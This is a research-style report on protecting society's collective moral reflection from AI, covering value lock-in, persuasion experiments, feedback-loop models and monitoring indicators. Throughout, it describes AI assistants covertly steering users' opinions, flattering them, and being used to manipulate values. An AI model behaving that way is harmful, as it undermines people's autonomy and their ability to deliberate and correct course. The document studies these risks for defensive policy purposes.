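# Institutional safeguards for collective reflection in a society that relies on AI

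## What collective reflection is and how AI could harm it

Collective reflection is the process by which a society examines and revises its values through argument, experience and institutions. It has no fixed participants or end date. Preachers, novelists, judges, teachers and parents all take part, mostly without thinking of it as one process, and a change in values can take several generations.

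The end of slavery in the British Empire is a familiar case. In 1750 most people in Britain accepted slavery as an ordinary part of trade, if they thought about it at all. Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, and a small committee formed in London in 1787 to campaign against it. Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved man, published his life story in 1789 and travelled the country selling it. Households gave up West Indian sugar. Planters answered with pamphlets warning of ruin. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and, after a large revolt of enslaved people in Jamaica, passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. By 1900 hardly anybody in Britain would have defended slavery in public.

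One person's moral thinking is part of collective reflection, but a person can reach a conclusion long before the group does. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, published a book against slaveholding in 1737, and his fellow Quakers disowned him. They took another twenty years to begin disciplining members who bought and sold slaves. They did so as a deliberating community, a group that forms and revises its values through its own discussion and practice.

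Ordinary lawmaking is narrower than collective reflection. It ends in a vote, and most of what it settles, such as the duty on tea, does not change a society's values. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 mattered enormously to the people it freed, but most of the argument that made it possible took place outside Parliament.

Births and deaths also contribute to collective reflection. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances because older generations die and newer ones hold better theories. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on the same turnover, with new people growing up without too much pressure to copy their elders' morals.

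A safeguard is a rule or institution meant to protect collective reflection, whatever values that reflection produces. In the British case, the right to petition Parliament and a press free of licensing served that purpose, and they helped the planters' pamphlets as much as Equiano's book.

### Value lock-in

Safeguards exist to prevent value lock-in, a state in which one set of values or beliefs is dominant and very hard to change. Lock-in can happen without AI. The video channel A Happier World explains it using ancient China. The centuries of war before unification were also a time of philosophical experiment, known as the "hundred schools of thought", and Confucianism was one school among many. The Qin dynasty, which unified China in 221 BC, suppressed this competition by force. The Han emperors who followed made Confucian learning the official doctrine. Candidates for office sat examinations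 on Confucian texts until 1905, so this lock-in lasted some two thousand years before it ended.

Writers disagree about how strictly to define value lock-in. The EA Forum entry *Value lock-in* reserves the term for a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Imperial China would not meet that definition, and neither would nearly anything else in history. MacAskill objects that the strict definition also excludes the cases that matter most, in which rulers who shape a society to their liking could change their minds but never do.

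He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which is based on uncertainty. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and none of them is at all likely to leave it. Under this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree.

A third definition of lock-in is easier to use for designing institutions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of ideas, values or beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink to the margins or vanish. One can look for this in a single country or profession without forecasting the future of civilisation. The paper also separates two kinds of damage. A population may settle on a false belief about facts, as when people believed that the sun goes round the earth, or on harmful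 values, for which the paper's examples are slavery and racism.

### Wei Dai's two problems

AI has become part of collective reflection within a few years. OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, told reporters around the start of December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use it every week, up from 900 million in February, and that over 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. That is about one person in seven using a single AI provider (a company or public body that trains and runs the models people use). The count doesn't distinguish people who ask how to convert cups to grams from people who ask whether to forgive a brother. The split between paying and non-paying users may matter more. Roughly eleven in twelve users pay nothing, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* describes a free tier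 supported by advertising, with advertising revenue reaching an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. Advertising products to people is not the same as changing their values, but it gives a company a commercial reason to care what its users want after they use its chatbot.

In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, described two ways AI could damage human values even if it does what its makers intend.

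One is unintentional corruption. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike the examples they learned from, a problem called distributional shift. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately chosen to make them fail, such as a photograph with changes too small to see that an image classifier mislabels. Dai suspected that human values have the same weaknesses. People formed their moral instincts in a limited range of circumstances, and outside that range their judgements may be little better than random.

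Dai gives the example of a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. People have no consistent instincts about whether the player may switch it off, whether it helps to save the game first if the player never means to resume it, or whether it matters that identical copies are running elsewhere. Refusing ever to switch anything off is not a safe default either, since it could waste resources that might do more good if used differently.

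A helpful AI could constantly push people into situations their values can't handle. It could give them new powers faster than their moral development can keep up, or invent pleasures that are harder to resist than any existing game or social network. A system that looks for what people like most is, in effect, searching for inputs that make their values fail. If asked for a moral argument, it might sincerely produce one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new addictions would arrive without AI, but worried that AI would speed up such inventions more than it would speed up understanding of how to handle them.

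Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the analogy with machines was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Dai replied that explicit reasoning goes wrong for long periods. Instinct and reasoning check each other, and Dai thought this often works against ordinary human persuaders but would probably fail against a much more powerful search for weak points. Dai cited cults and Nazism as cases where the check has already failed. Shah came to agree, on balance, that some arguments would defeat careful human reasoning, but pointed out that such reasoning has served people well in environments very different from the ones they evolved in. That is a good reason to be less alarmed, although people had many generations to adjust to cities and money, and Dai was worried about the speed of the change.

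The other problem is deliberate manipulation. When many owners each have their own AI systems, each owner gains by using AI to shift other people's values in a convenient direction, even when the others lose more than the owner gains. Dai thought attack would be easier than defence. It is easy to check whether a target now holds the view an attacker wants, and that makes it easy to train a system to attack. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation but would also sacrifice one's own moral development. Dai added that people with simple, fixed values have an advantage over people who are unsure of theirs, because fixed values are easier to protect and promote. This would make the people most inclined to reflect the easiest to manipulate.

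### Why obedience is not enough

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and helps the people in charge of it get what they want. Corrigibility offers very little protection against manipulation, because a manipulator's corrigible AI will help the manipulator.

Unintentional corruption is the more contested case. Dai and Shah debated it in the comments on Dai's 2019 post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Shah argued optimistically that the people overseeing AI would know about the risk to their values, be cautious, and tell the system so, and that a corrigible AI would then take care not to corrupt them. It could even help them develop a theory of value corruption and hold back risky questions until the theory was ready.

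Dai had three replies. First, competition pushes AI providers to give users what they ask for, so millions of ordinary users would need to be as cautious as the overseers. Second, if the systems answered to the companies and could refuse their users, the companies would hold enormous power, which also corrupts. Third, in a fast-moving world a corrigible AI has to keep asking its overseer what to do. Those questions may themselves corrupt the overseer, and caution does not help an overseer who does not know which questions are dangerous.

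Shah conceded the point about companies' power but replied that most of these difficulties would exist without AI. That may be true, but Dai expected AI designers to put more effort into technical ability than into philosophical ability, because the market pays for technical ability, and this would widen the existing gap between the two. Shah accepted that obedient AI and good overseers would not clearly solve the problem of deliberate manipulation. He called it a problem of incentives for strategy and policy work to address, and institutions can change incentives.

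### Four failures and the safeguard for each

Put in terms of a whole society, Dai's worries become four ways for collective reflection to fail. Only steering requires somebody to intend it.

Narrowing is a loss of variety in what people believe and value. Qiu and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could produce it. Models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users as if from an independent authority, and then learn from the users they have influenced. Agreement between models and users then looks like new evidence, even though it partly results from their influence on each other. The loop can entrench a mistake that no single person or company chose, and Qiu and colleagues report signs of the loop in real ChatGPT conversations. The safeguard against narrowing is to keep many deliberating communities fairly independent, so that they do not all share the same sources of influence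 and error, and one community can reveal another's mistakes.

Steering is the deliberate use of AI to move people's values in a chosen direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI dangers, raises the possibility that people's beliefs could come to depend almost entirely on which AI systems they use most. This is speculation about highly persuasive systems, but however persuasive AI becomes, the more people rely on one provider, the more anyone gains by controlling or corrupting it. Limits on the influence of any one provider reduce that gain and mean that a successful manipulator reaches only some of the population.

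Haste means making decisions that later generations could not undo, or could undo only at enormous cost, before a society has had time to think them over. In work published by Forethought, MacAskill argues that advanced AI could drive a technological explosion that, within years or decades, produces many of the inventions that make values permanent. He expects that the future could go quite suddenly from open to largely settled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a believer who alters their own mind, and perhaps their children's, so that no argument can ever shake the faith. It also describes agreements that could continue indefinitely after both parties had come to regret them. The safeguard is to delay such decisions. The extreme form of delay is the "long reflection", a long stable period for settling moral questions before anything becomes permanent.

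The last failure is the loss of the ability to deliberate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls one route to it the trust trap. People trust an assistant that fits their past preferences well, so they use it more, and its influence then keeps those preferences from changing. Flattery makes this worse by hiding the gap between what the assistant assumes people want and what they would now want. To control an AI, people must be able to overrule it and to notice when they should. Heavy reliance can weaken their ability to notice, even if they formally keep the power to overrule. The trust trap is an interpretation of results from a model, so it shows how the decline could happen but not how common it is. The safeguard aimed at this decline is unassisted deliberation, in which people keep the skill in use by discussing and deciding without AI.

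The pairing shows what each safeguard is mainly for, but their effects overlap considerably. Independent communities also make steering harder, and a delay does little for people who have lost the ability to use it.

### Protecting a procedure

The four safeguards protect the process of collective reflection and don't include a list of good values. Such a list, written in Britain in 1750, would very likely have protected slave ownership and treated Equiano's book as a corrupting influence. People today are no better placed to know which of their own convictions will look as wrong in two centuries. Protecting the process can also win support from people who disagree about where it should lead, because each of them can hope to persuade the rest.

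There is also a practical reason, which follows from Dai's point about defence. If nobody can reliably tell manipulation from good argument, an official whose job is to block harmful persuasion will block some good arguments and let some manipulation through. Rules about how many people may depend on one provider, or how long a decision must wait, do not require anyone to judge the arguments.

MacAskill holds a similar view of lock-in. He writes that if lock-in is inevitable, we should promote open-minded and exploratory values, but that it would be better to remove the risk altogether (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023, a critical discussion of his 2022 book). He also calls for institutions that preserve "a plurality of values and the possibility of desirable moral progress" (quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*).

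A procedure is not perfectly neutral, though. A community that regards its morality as revealed and final has little use for a process of revision, and will be partly right to see safeguards for that process as taking sides. Rules for how values may change can also become entrenched, so that later generations cannot alter them. But the designer can fairly claim that these safeguards commit a society to much less than any list of values would, provided that people keep the power to amend them.

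The rest of this report follows the order of the work itself. It starts with finding out whether harm is occurring, then covers keeping communities independent, slowing irreversible decisions, limiting AI providers, and setting up deliberation without AI. Next it covers how to keep these safeguards in place under competition. This requires decoupling, which means arranging things so that the outcome of deliberation does not depend on who is winning an economic, political or military contest. The report ends with how to check that the safeguards do not block moral progress.

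## Checking whether AI is changing and narrowing people's values

Safeguards cost money and inconvenience people, so it makes sense to find out first whether AI is damaging collective reflection. That means asking whether AI changes what individuals think, whether the changes last, and whether they push most people the same way. Showing that AI can change minds proves little, since newspapers, sermons and friends do too. Values narrow only if the changes last and mostly go in the same direction. If AI moved people in many different directions, society might end up with more variety than before.

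There is strong evidence that AI can change people's minds, some evidence on how long the changes last, and very little on whether the changes move people toward the same views.

### Does AI change what individuals think?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that offered to finish their sentences and had hidden instructions to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it in their posts.

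People who had written with an AI assistant also answered differently in a survey afterwards, without the assistant. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. The average answer moved by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22), the usual measure of how widely answers spread. The hostile assistant moved answers by a similar amount in the other direction (d = 0.19). Even among people who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were lopsided. The experiment covered one topic, which the researchers chose because few people have entrenched views on it, and participants took the survey in the same sitting as the writing.

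One of those researchers, Mor Naaman of Cornell University, later led a test of harder questions, such as the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should vote. This work, which first appeared as *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, involved 2,582 people in two experiments. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect, which is discouraging because warning labels are among the easiest safeguards to introduce.

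Other researchers have told AI to persuade people openly, in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When GPT-4 had basic demographic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the debates where one side did better than the other. This seemed to support the fear that AI will find each person's weak points.

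Larger studies, however, suggest that personalization adds little to AI persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model for about nine minutes on average. Giving the model personal information about the user increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked much better, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. It found no clear gain from conversation either, whereas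 the British study found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message. The British result deserves more weight because the sample is so large, though the two studies were done in different countries.

So far, AI persuades mainly by producing many claims quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points on the same 0 to 100 scale, but its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching vanished when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. AI also got people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the canvassers did. Worryingly, participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost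 no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

All of this concerns opinions on policy or a single public question. Two smaller experiments from 2026 get closer to values.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas alone, then discussed them a week later with one of two chatbots. One chatbot reasoned from fixed moral rules, such as never deliberately harming an innocent person, and the other from total consequences. People moved towards whichever principle their chatbot used. In a follow-up with 274 Americans, the rule-based chatbot also lowered support for new laws by strengthening people's rule-based thinking, even though nobody had discussed politics. Support fell for proposals that usually appeal to opposite political camps, including abortion rights, compulsory military service and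 tighter gun control. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that endorsing a new law feels like an act that might break a moral rule, while leaving things alone does not. An AI like that would shift people towards existing law without arguing for it. The consequence-based chatbot also changed people's moral thinking, but it had no consistent effect on their policy views.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts a person had rated very wrong and for strictness on acts they had rated minor. Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued, and people found it no more convincing than a neutral chatbot that avoided moral topics. A sample of 53 would be a weak basis for policy. The chatbot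 also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and chance could produce a similar shift, because extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate things twice. The team reports that it checked for this and ruled it out.

In these experiments the researchers chose the topic, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do of their own accord. The study used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. Among other things, it looked for users who hand moral judgements to the AI, for instance by asking whether a partner is abusive, or "am I wrong?", and accepting the verdict. Anthropic puts severe cases at about one conversation in 2,100, which would be roughly 48,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. Users rarely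 pushed back, and they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations where the risk was moderate or severe. The study found no case in which someone's value judgements had demonstrably changed. But its method could only catch a change if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, so it mostly measures how often people ask for moral verdicts.

### Do the changes last?

Four of these studies went back to people later. The table shows how much of each effect was left.

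| Study | What it measured | Straight after | Later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Rule-based thinking, gap between the two chatbot groups | d = 0.90 | d = 0.53 after two weeks | about 59% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Consequence-based thinking, same gap | d = 0.98 | d = 0.73 after two weeks | about 74% |
| Teng and colleagues | Shift towards leniency on a nine-point scale | 0.50 points | 0.67 points after two weeks | all of it |
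| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Shift on British political issues | 100% | after one month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Shift on British policy issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Apart from the very small Hong Kong study, the figures decline much as memories fade. They measure different things, so fitting a single curve to them would be unwise. Lyu's participants also answered the same twenty dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot, and some may simply have remembered their earlier answers.

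Corrections of factual beliefs may last longer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

The effect in the last row of the table is small, at 1.9 points out of 100, but it is what remained of a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. The effect of the human persuaders had shrunk too far to detect. Nobody knows whether daily conversations with an AI would add up to a larger effect, or whether people would get used to the AI and discount it.

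### Do the changes run the same way?

Persuasion experiments cannot show whether AI is narrowing people's values, because the researchers decide which side the AI takes. Outside the laboratory, the direction of AI's influence depends on the models people use. *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of 2.5 million realistic writing requests on political issues, gives some cause for concern, since on a subset of 20 issues every model tested leaned the same way.

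The best direct evidence of narrowing concerns writing style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks grounded in their own cultures, with and without suggestions from a Western-centred model. The suggestions pulled the Indian writers towards Western styles and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. But someone may describe a family wedding in a more Western style without changing their views on marriage.

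There is also a hint of narrowing in the 2026 contest with human persuaders. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the position it argued for, and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable. It won over 48% of opponents, while the human groups won over between 24% and 34%. AI's lead was smaller among people who began favourable partly because they had less room to move. Still, if one persuader argues the same position to everybody and most changes the minds of those furthest from it, people's views will end up closer together.

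Some results are evidence against narrowing. Qiu and colleagues analyzed real chat logs and found that the variety in users' messages fell after new GPT releases but rose over time in some cases. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. Both sides became more willing to let their opponents speak up for their views, and participants' policy positions did not change. AI's effect on disagreement seems to depend a good deal on what its designers ask it to do.

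### Gaps in the evidence

Most of these studies measure policy opinions, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing what they care about. Someone who learns that the bus company is nearly bankrupt may accept higher fares while still valuing public transport as much as ever. The studies that do measure moral judgement stop after two or three weeks, but moral change can take generations, as it did with British opinion on slavery.

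Participants in these experiments are also often new to the AI system, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out, whereas in ordinary life people return to the same assistant for months and form expectations of it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies use a one-off task, such as rating a single message. Researchers have begun to fill this gap with datasets such as *Talk2AI* (2026), which contains over 30,000 conversational turns recorded over several waves. But even a good year-long experiment would reveal little about a change that takes twenty years.

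### Four indicators to monitor

A national statistics office or a group of universities could track people's values with surveys and short tests, repeated every year on a fresh random sample. They should start soon, because the comparison group of people who don't use AI shrinks every year. They should also work in person, since people taking part online can have a chatbot answer for them.

The simplest measure is the variety of reasons people give for their moral views. Interviewers would ask for views on a dozen moral questions, such as assisted dying or eating meat, and then ask why. Researchers would count the distinct reasons and calculate what share of people give the three most common. The warning sign would be a shrinking list of reasons while the split between for and against stays the same. Religious or local reasons might disappear first, or people in distant towns might start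 using the same phrases.

Collecting reasons from the internet would be cheaper but misleading. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI help systematically changes how writers and their opinions come across, so online text may look more uniform than the people who wrote it. Counting reasons can also overstate the variety of people's views, if they recite a long list from a chatbot and believe none of it. A shrinking count may also be a good sign, if people have dropped arguments that turned out to be wrong.

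Differences in opinion between regions and groups are easier to track, since many countries already run surveys of values. The gaps between groups matter more here than the average, which can stay almost still while opinions converge. Suppose two regions of equal size average 30 and 70 out of 100 on some moral question, and everybody's AI assistant leans towards 60. If each region moves a tenth of the way there, they end up at 33 and 69. The gap between them shrinks from 40 to 36, while the national average rises only from 50 to 51, a change that is easy to miss. The most worrying pattern would be long-standing differences closing within a few years, and closing faster among heavy users of AI than among light users of the same age and education.

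This indicator would have raised a false alarm in Britain between 1750 and 1900, when nearly all variety of opinion about slavery disappeared. It can also miss real problems, such as a country split into two camps that each repeat a single set of arguments. Variance there is high even though there are very few ideas, so the indicator needs to be read alongside the count of reasons. It also misses a change in which every region moves the same distance in the same direction, because the gaps between regions stay the same.

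A new model release allows a sharper test because it has a known date, so monitors could survey the public before and after it. They would also put a fixed set of questions to each new model and note where its answers had changed. The warning sign would be a provider's own users moving towards the new answers while other people's views stayed the same. Updates can matter more than their announcements suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, seven months apart and about the same size, and found that the older one shifted opinions by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8.

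Elections, wars and other events can also change people's values in the month a model is released. Sharma and colleagues ran into a related difficulty. In conversations that users had sent in as feedback, risky patterns became more common after May 2025, about when Anthropic released two new models, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were responsible or whether different people had started sending feedback. Slow changes produce no jump, so the absence of one in the month after a release is weak evidence that the model had no effect. Providers could make the test much more reliable by giving each new model to a random group of users a few weeks early, and a regulator could require this.

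The remaining indicator is whether people can argue a case without help. Examiners would give a sample of adults twenty minutes, without devices, to defend their view on a moral question and then make the best case against it. Markers would score the answers without knowing who wrote them or when. Falling scores over several years would be a bad sign, particularly for the opposing case, because people who cannot state the other side are unlikely to notice when it is right.

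People can keep an AI's biases after they stop using it, which is a reason to test them with the AI switched off. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people sorted images for a mock medical diagnosis with advice from a biased AI and kept making its mistakes after the advice stopped. Naaman, who ran the writing experiments, turns to AI only after he has written down his own thoughts.

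Scores could fall for harmless reasons, such as people getting out of practice at writing by hand. Sharma and colleagues compare this to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once everyone has GPS, and argue that losing a skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Rising scores can also mislead. People who have absorbed a chatbot's arguments may write better answers but make the same arguments as everyone else who used it, so markers need to compare answers with each other as well as grade them.

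## Working out when AI influence becomes lock-in

Most experiments so far have tested what happens when an AI influences people once or a few times. Nobody has run an experiment in which the AI then learns from the people it has influenced, influences them again, and repeats this for years, so researchers have built mathematical models of this feedback loop.

Two models of AI influence end differently. In one, people and an AI repeat each other's views and mistake the repetition for new evidence, and the whole group can settle permanently on a wrong answer. In the other, a personal assistant keeps drawing its user back to the values they used to hold, so the user keeps adapting to a changing world but lags behind it. Both teams call the result lock-in, but a society stuck on a wrong answer needs different safeguards from one that adapts slowly.

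### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues imagine a group trying to estimate an unknown number, such as how many fish live in a lake. The group has N members, one AI and N − 1 human users. In every round, each member takes a fresh measurement, which is right on average but a little off each time. A member's private belief is the average of their own measurements. A belief's precision is the amount of evidence behind it, and the precision of a private belief grows by the same amount every round.

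Members also have a combined belief, which mixes their private belief with what they hear from others, giving more weight to whatever is more precise. The AI hears every user's combined belief, but users hear only the AI. L1 is the AI's trust in each user, and L2 is each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means accepting the other side's stated precision in full, 0.1 means counting a tenth of it, and 0 means ignoring it.

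This is the feedback loop described earlier, with users mistaking the AI for an independent source. Each time the same measurement comes back to them, they count it as new evidence.

Suppose there are 100 users, so N = 101, L1 and L2 are both 0.1, and each user's combined belief has 10 units of precision. The AI counts a tenth of each user's precision, or 1 unit, for a total of 100 units. Each user then counts a tenth of the AI's 100 units and gains 10. Every user gets back as much precision as they put in, and none of it comes from a new measurement. In general, one trip round the loop multiplies precision by (N − 1) × L1 × L2, which here is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

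Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to reach the right number eventually if the product is 1 or less, and certain to settle on a wrong one if it is more than 1. With both trust levels at 0.2, for example, the loop multiplies precision by 4 on each trip, so 10 units become 40 and then 160. Real measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so a new one soon counts for almost nothing, and the group stays with whatever the first few rounds happened to suggest. With both levels at 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25, so the precision fed back through the loop shrinks on each trip. The team also ran the model 15 times at each of three values of the product. The group found the right number at 0.9, moved toward it but became overconfident at 1.0, and ended up wrong in every run at 1.1.

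"Wrong" here means anything other than exactly right, and the theorem doesn't specify how large the error is. If users' errors are independent, the average of 100 early measurements will be off by only about a tenth of one person's typical error, so the group's belief will freeze quite close to the truth. The larger danger is that the group can no longer respond to better evidence. Users' private beliefs keep getting more accurate. (The theorem as printed refers to the private belief, but the proof concerns the combined one.) People's own experience therefore still contains evidence that could correct the group, but the echo outweighs it.

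Qiu and colleagues warn against simply putting a billion users into the formula. With L2 at 0.1, that would imply the loop amplifies itself once the AI trusts each user more than a hundred-millionth as much as itself. But people trust each member less as a group grows, and a poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If an AI treats all its users together as one source, L1 shrinks as N grows and the product is simply L2, so the loop amplifies itself only if users trust the AI more than their own evidence. The result depends on whether an AI adds up its users' influence or averages it, and the team has no measurements of L1 or L2 for a real system.

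The double counting is plausible even among rational users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that a perfectly rational person is misled if they assume a chatbot is basing its answers on facts about the world when it is basing them on what they have just told it.

AI systems also double count evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small language models sets of reports labelled to show which ones repeated others. After ordinary training on the task, eight repetitions quoting a model's own earlier answers shifted its belief by about as much as a move from 50% to 73%. Training that penalised models for counting repeats cut the shift to the equivalent of a move from 50% to 52%. This remedy is promising, but the researchers told the models where each report came from, and ordinary conversation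 has no such labels.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in text, using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and one authority they all consulted. In each round the authority read people's views and replied, and each simulated person then restated their own view in under ten words. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring. After 200 rounds, opinions on all four had bunched together near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, people started in two opposing clusters, with an average near the middle, and ended up around 0.9.

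The instructions explain at least part of this. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, ordered them to take an unambiguous stance, and forbade them to call the matter "a complex issue". People who aren't allowed to hedge will end up at the extremes more often. The simulated people also received no new evidence from outside, which the team hopes to add in later simulations.

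Another problem is that language models have leanings of their own. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) shows how a small, steady bias affects a population of AI agents. If agents start with 5% credence in a false claim, and each round of talk adds one percentage point, they will be certain of it after 95 rounds, whatever the evidence. Real people may also behave differently from simulated ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of AI agents revising stories lost variety, while mixed groups of agents and people kept a better balance of creativity and variety. The simulation shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but it provides little evidence of how often it would with human beings.

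### The test on real conversations

The chat logs mentioned earlier come from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models through a separate website. After removing what looked like automated traffic, the team used AI to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the messages and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts near the trunk and specific ones at the tips. Two concepts are far apart if their branches meet only near the trunk. The variety score is the average distance between random pairs of concepts, and runs from 0, where every concept is the same, to 1, where all are unrelated. The main analysis looked at the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

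The team expected variety to fall over time, and to fall faster after the website switched to a newer model version. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on the day of a switch would suggest that the model caused it.

On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. Over the whole year, though, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model. The researchers suggest that some users may have discovered more uses for the chatbot over time. They also compared each of the heaviest 1% of users with themselves. Variety was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

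These results fall well short of proving that the loop exists. The score measures which subjects people raise, so asking for essays on both sides of the abortion debate scores much the same as asking for the same side twice. The loop also requires each new model to have learned from people whom the old one influenced, which cannot be determined from the logs. A new version that was better at certain tasks might attract more of those tasks and produce the same drop. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occur, and suggest randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

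### An assistant that remembers your old self

A single user with a personal assistant is the case N = 2. The threshold is then L1 × L2 = 1, so the loop takes hold only if at least one side trusts the other more than itself. But the assistant can affect the user's values without double counting, by treating the user as the person they used to be.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, examines when AI influence becomes lock-in. Their model tracks three things over time: the user's present values, the assistant's picture of those values, and the values that would best suit the user's circumstances. The third changes as circumstances do. As a population ages, for example, people may do better if they care more about looking after elderly relatives.

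Three numbers drive the model:

- *a* is the assistant's influence. In each step the user moves this fraction of the way back towards the assistant's picture of them.
- *l* is how fast the assistant learns. In each step its picture moves this fraction of the way towards the user's present values.
- *w* is how fast the user learns from experience. In each step the user moves this fraction of the way towards the values that suit their circumstances.

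The researchers' default settings are *a* = 0.1, *l* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05. If circumstances shift by one unit per step, the user and the assistant must also move one unit per step once the gaps between them stop changing. The assistant closes only a tenth of its distance to the user each step, so it keeps pace by staying 10 units behind. It then pulls the user back by a tenth of that distance, or 1 unit per step. Experience must therefore move the user forward 2 units per step, one to keep up with circumstances and one to cancel the assistant's pull. Since experience closes only 5% of the gap between the user and circumstances each step, that gap must be 40 units.

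The general formula for the lag is (*a* + *l*) / (*l* × *w*), here 0.2 / 0.005 = 40. Without an assistant the lag is 1 / *w*, or 20, so the assistant doubles it. The researchers prove that any increase in *a* makes the total error larger, so any fixed amount of influence adds error in this model. The user is also unlikely to notice, because the gap between user and assistant is 10 units however strong the pull is, and a more influential assistant therefore doesn't feel any more out of date.

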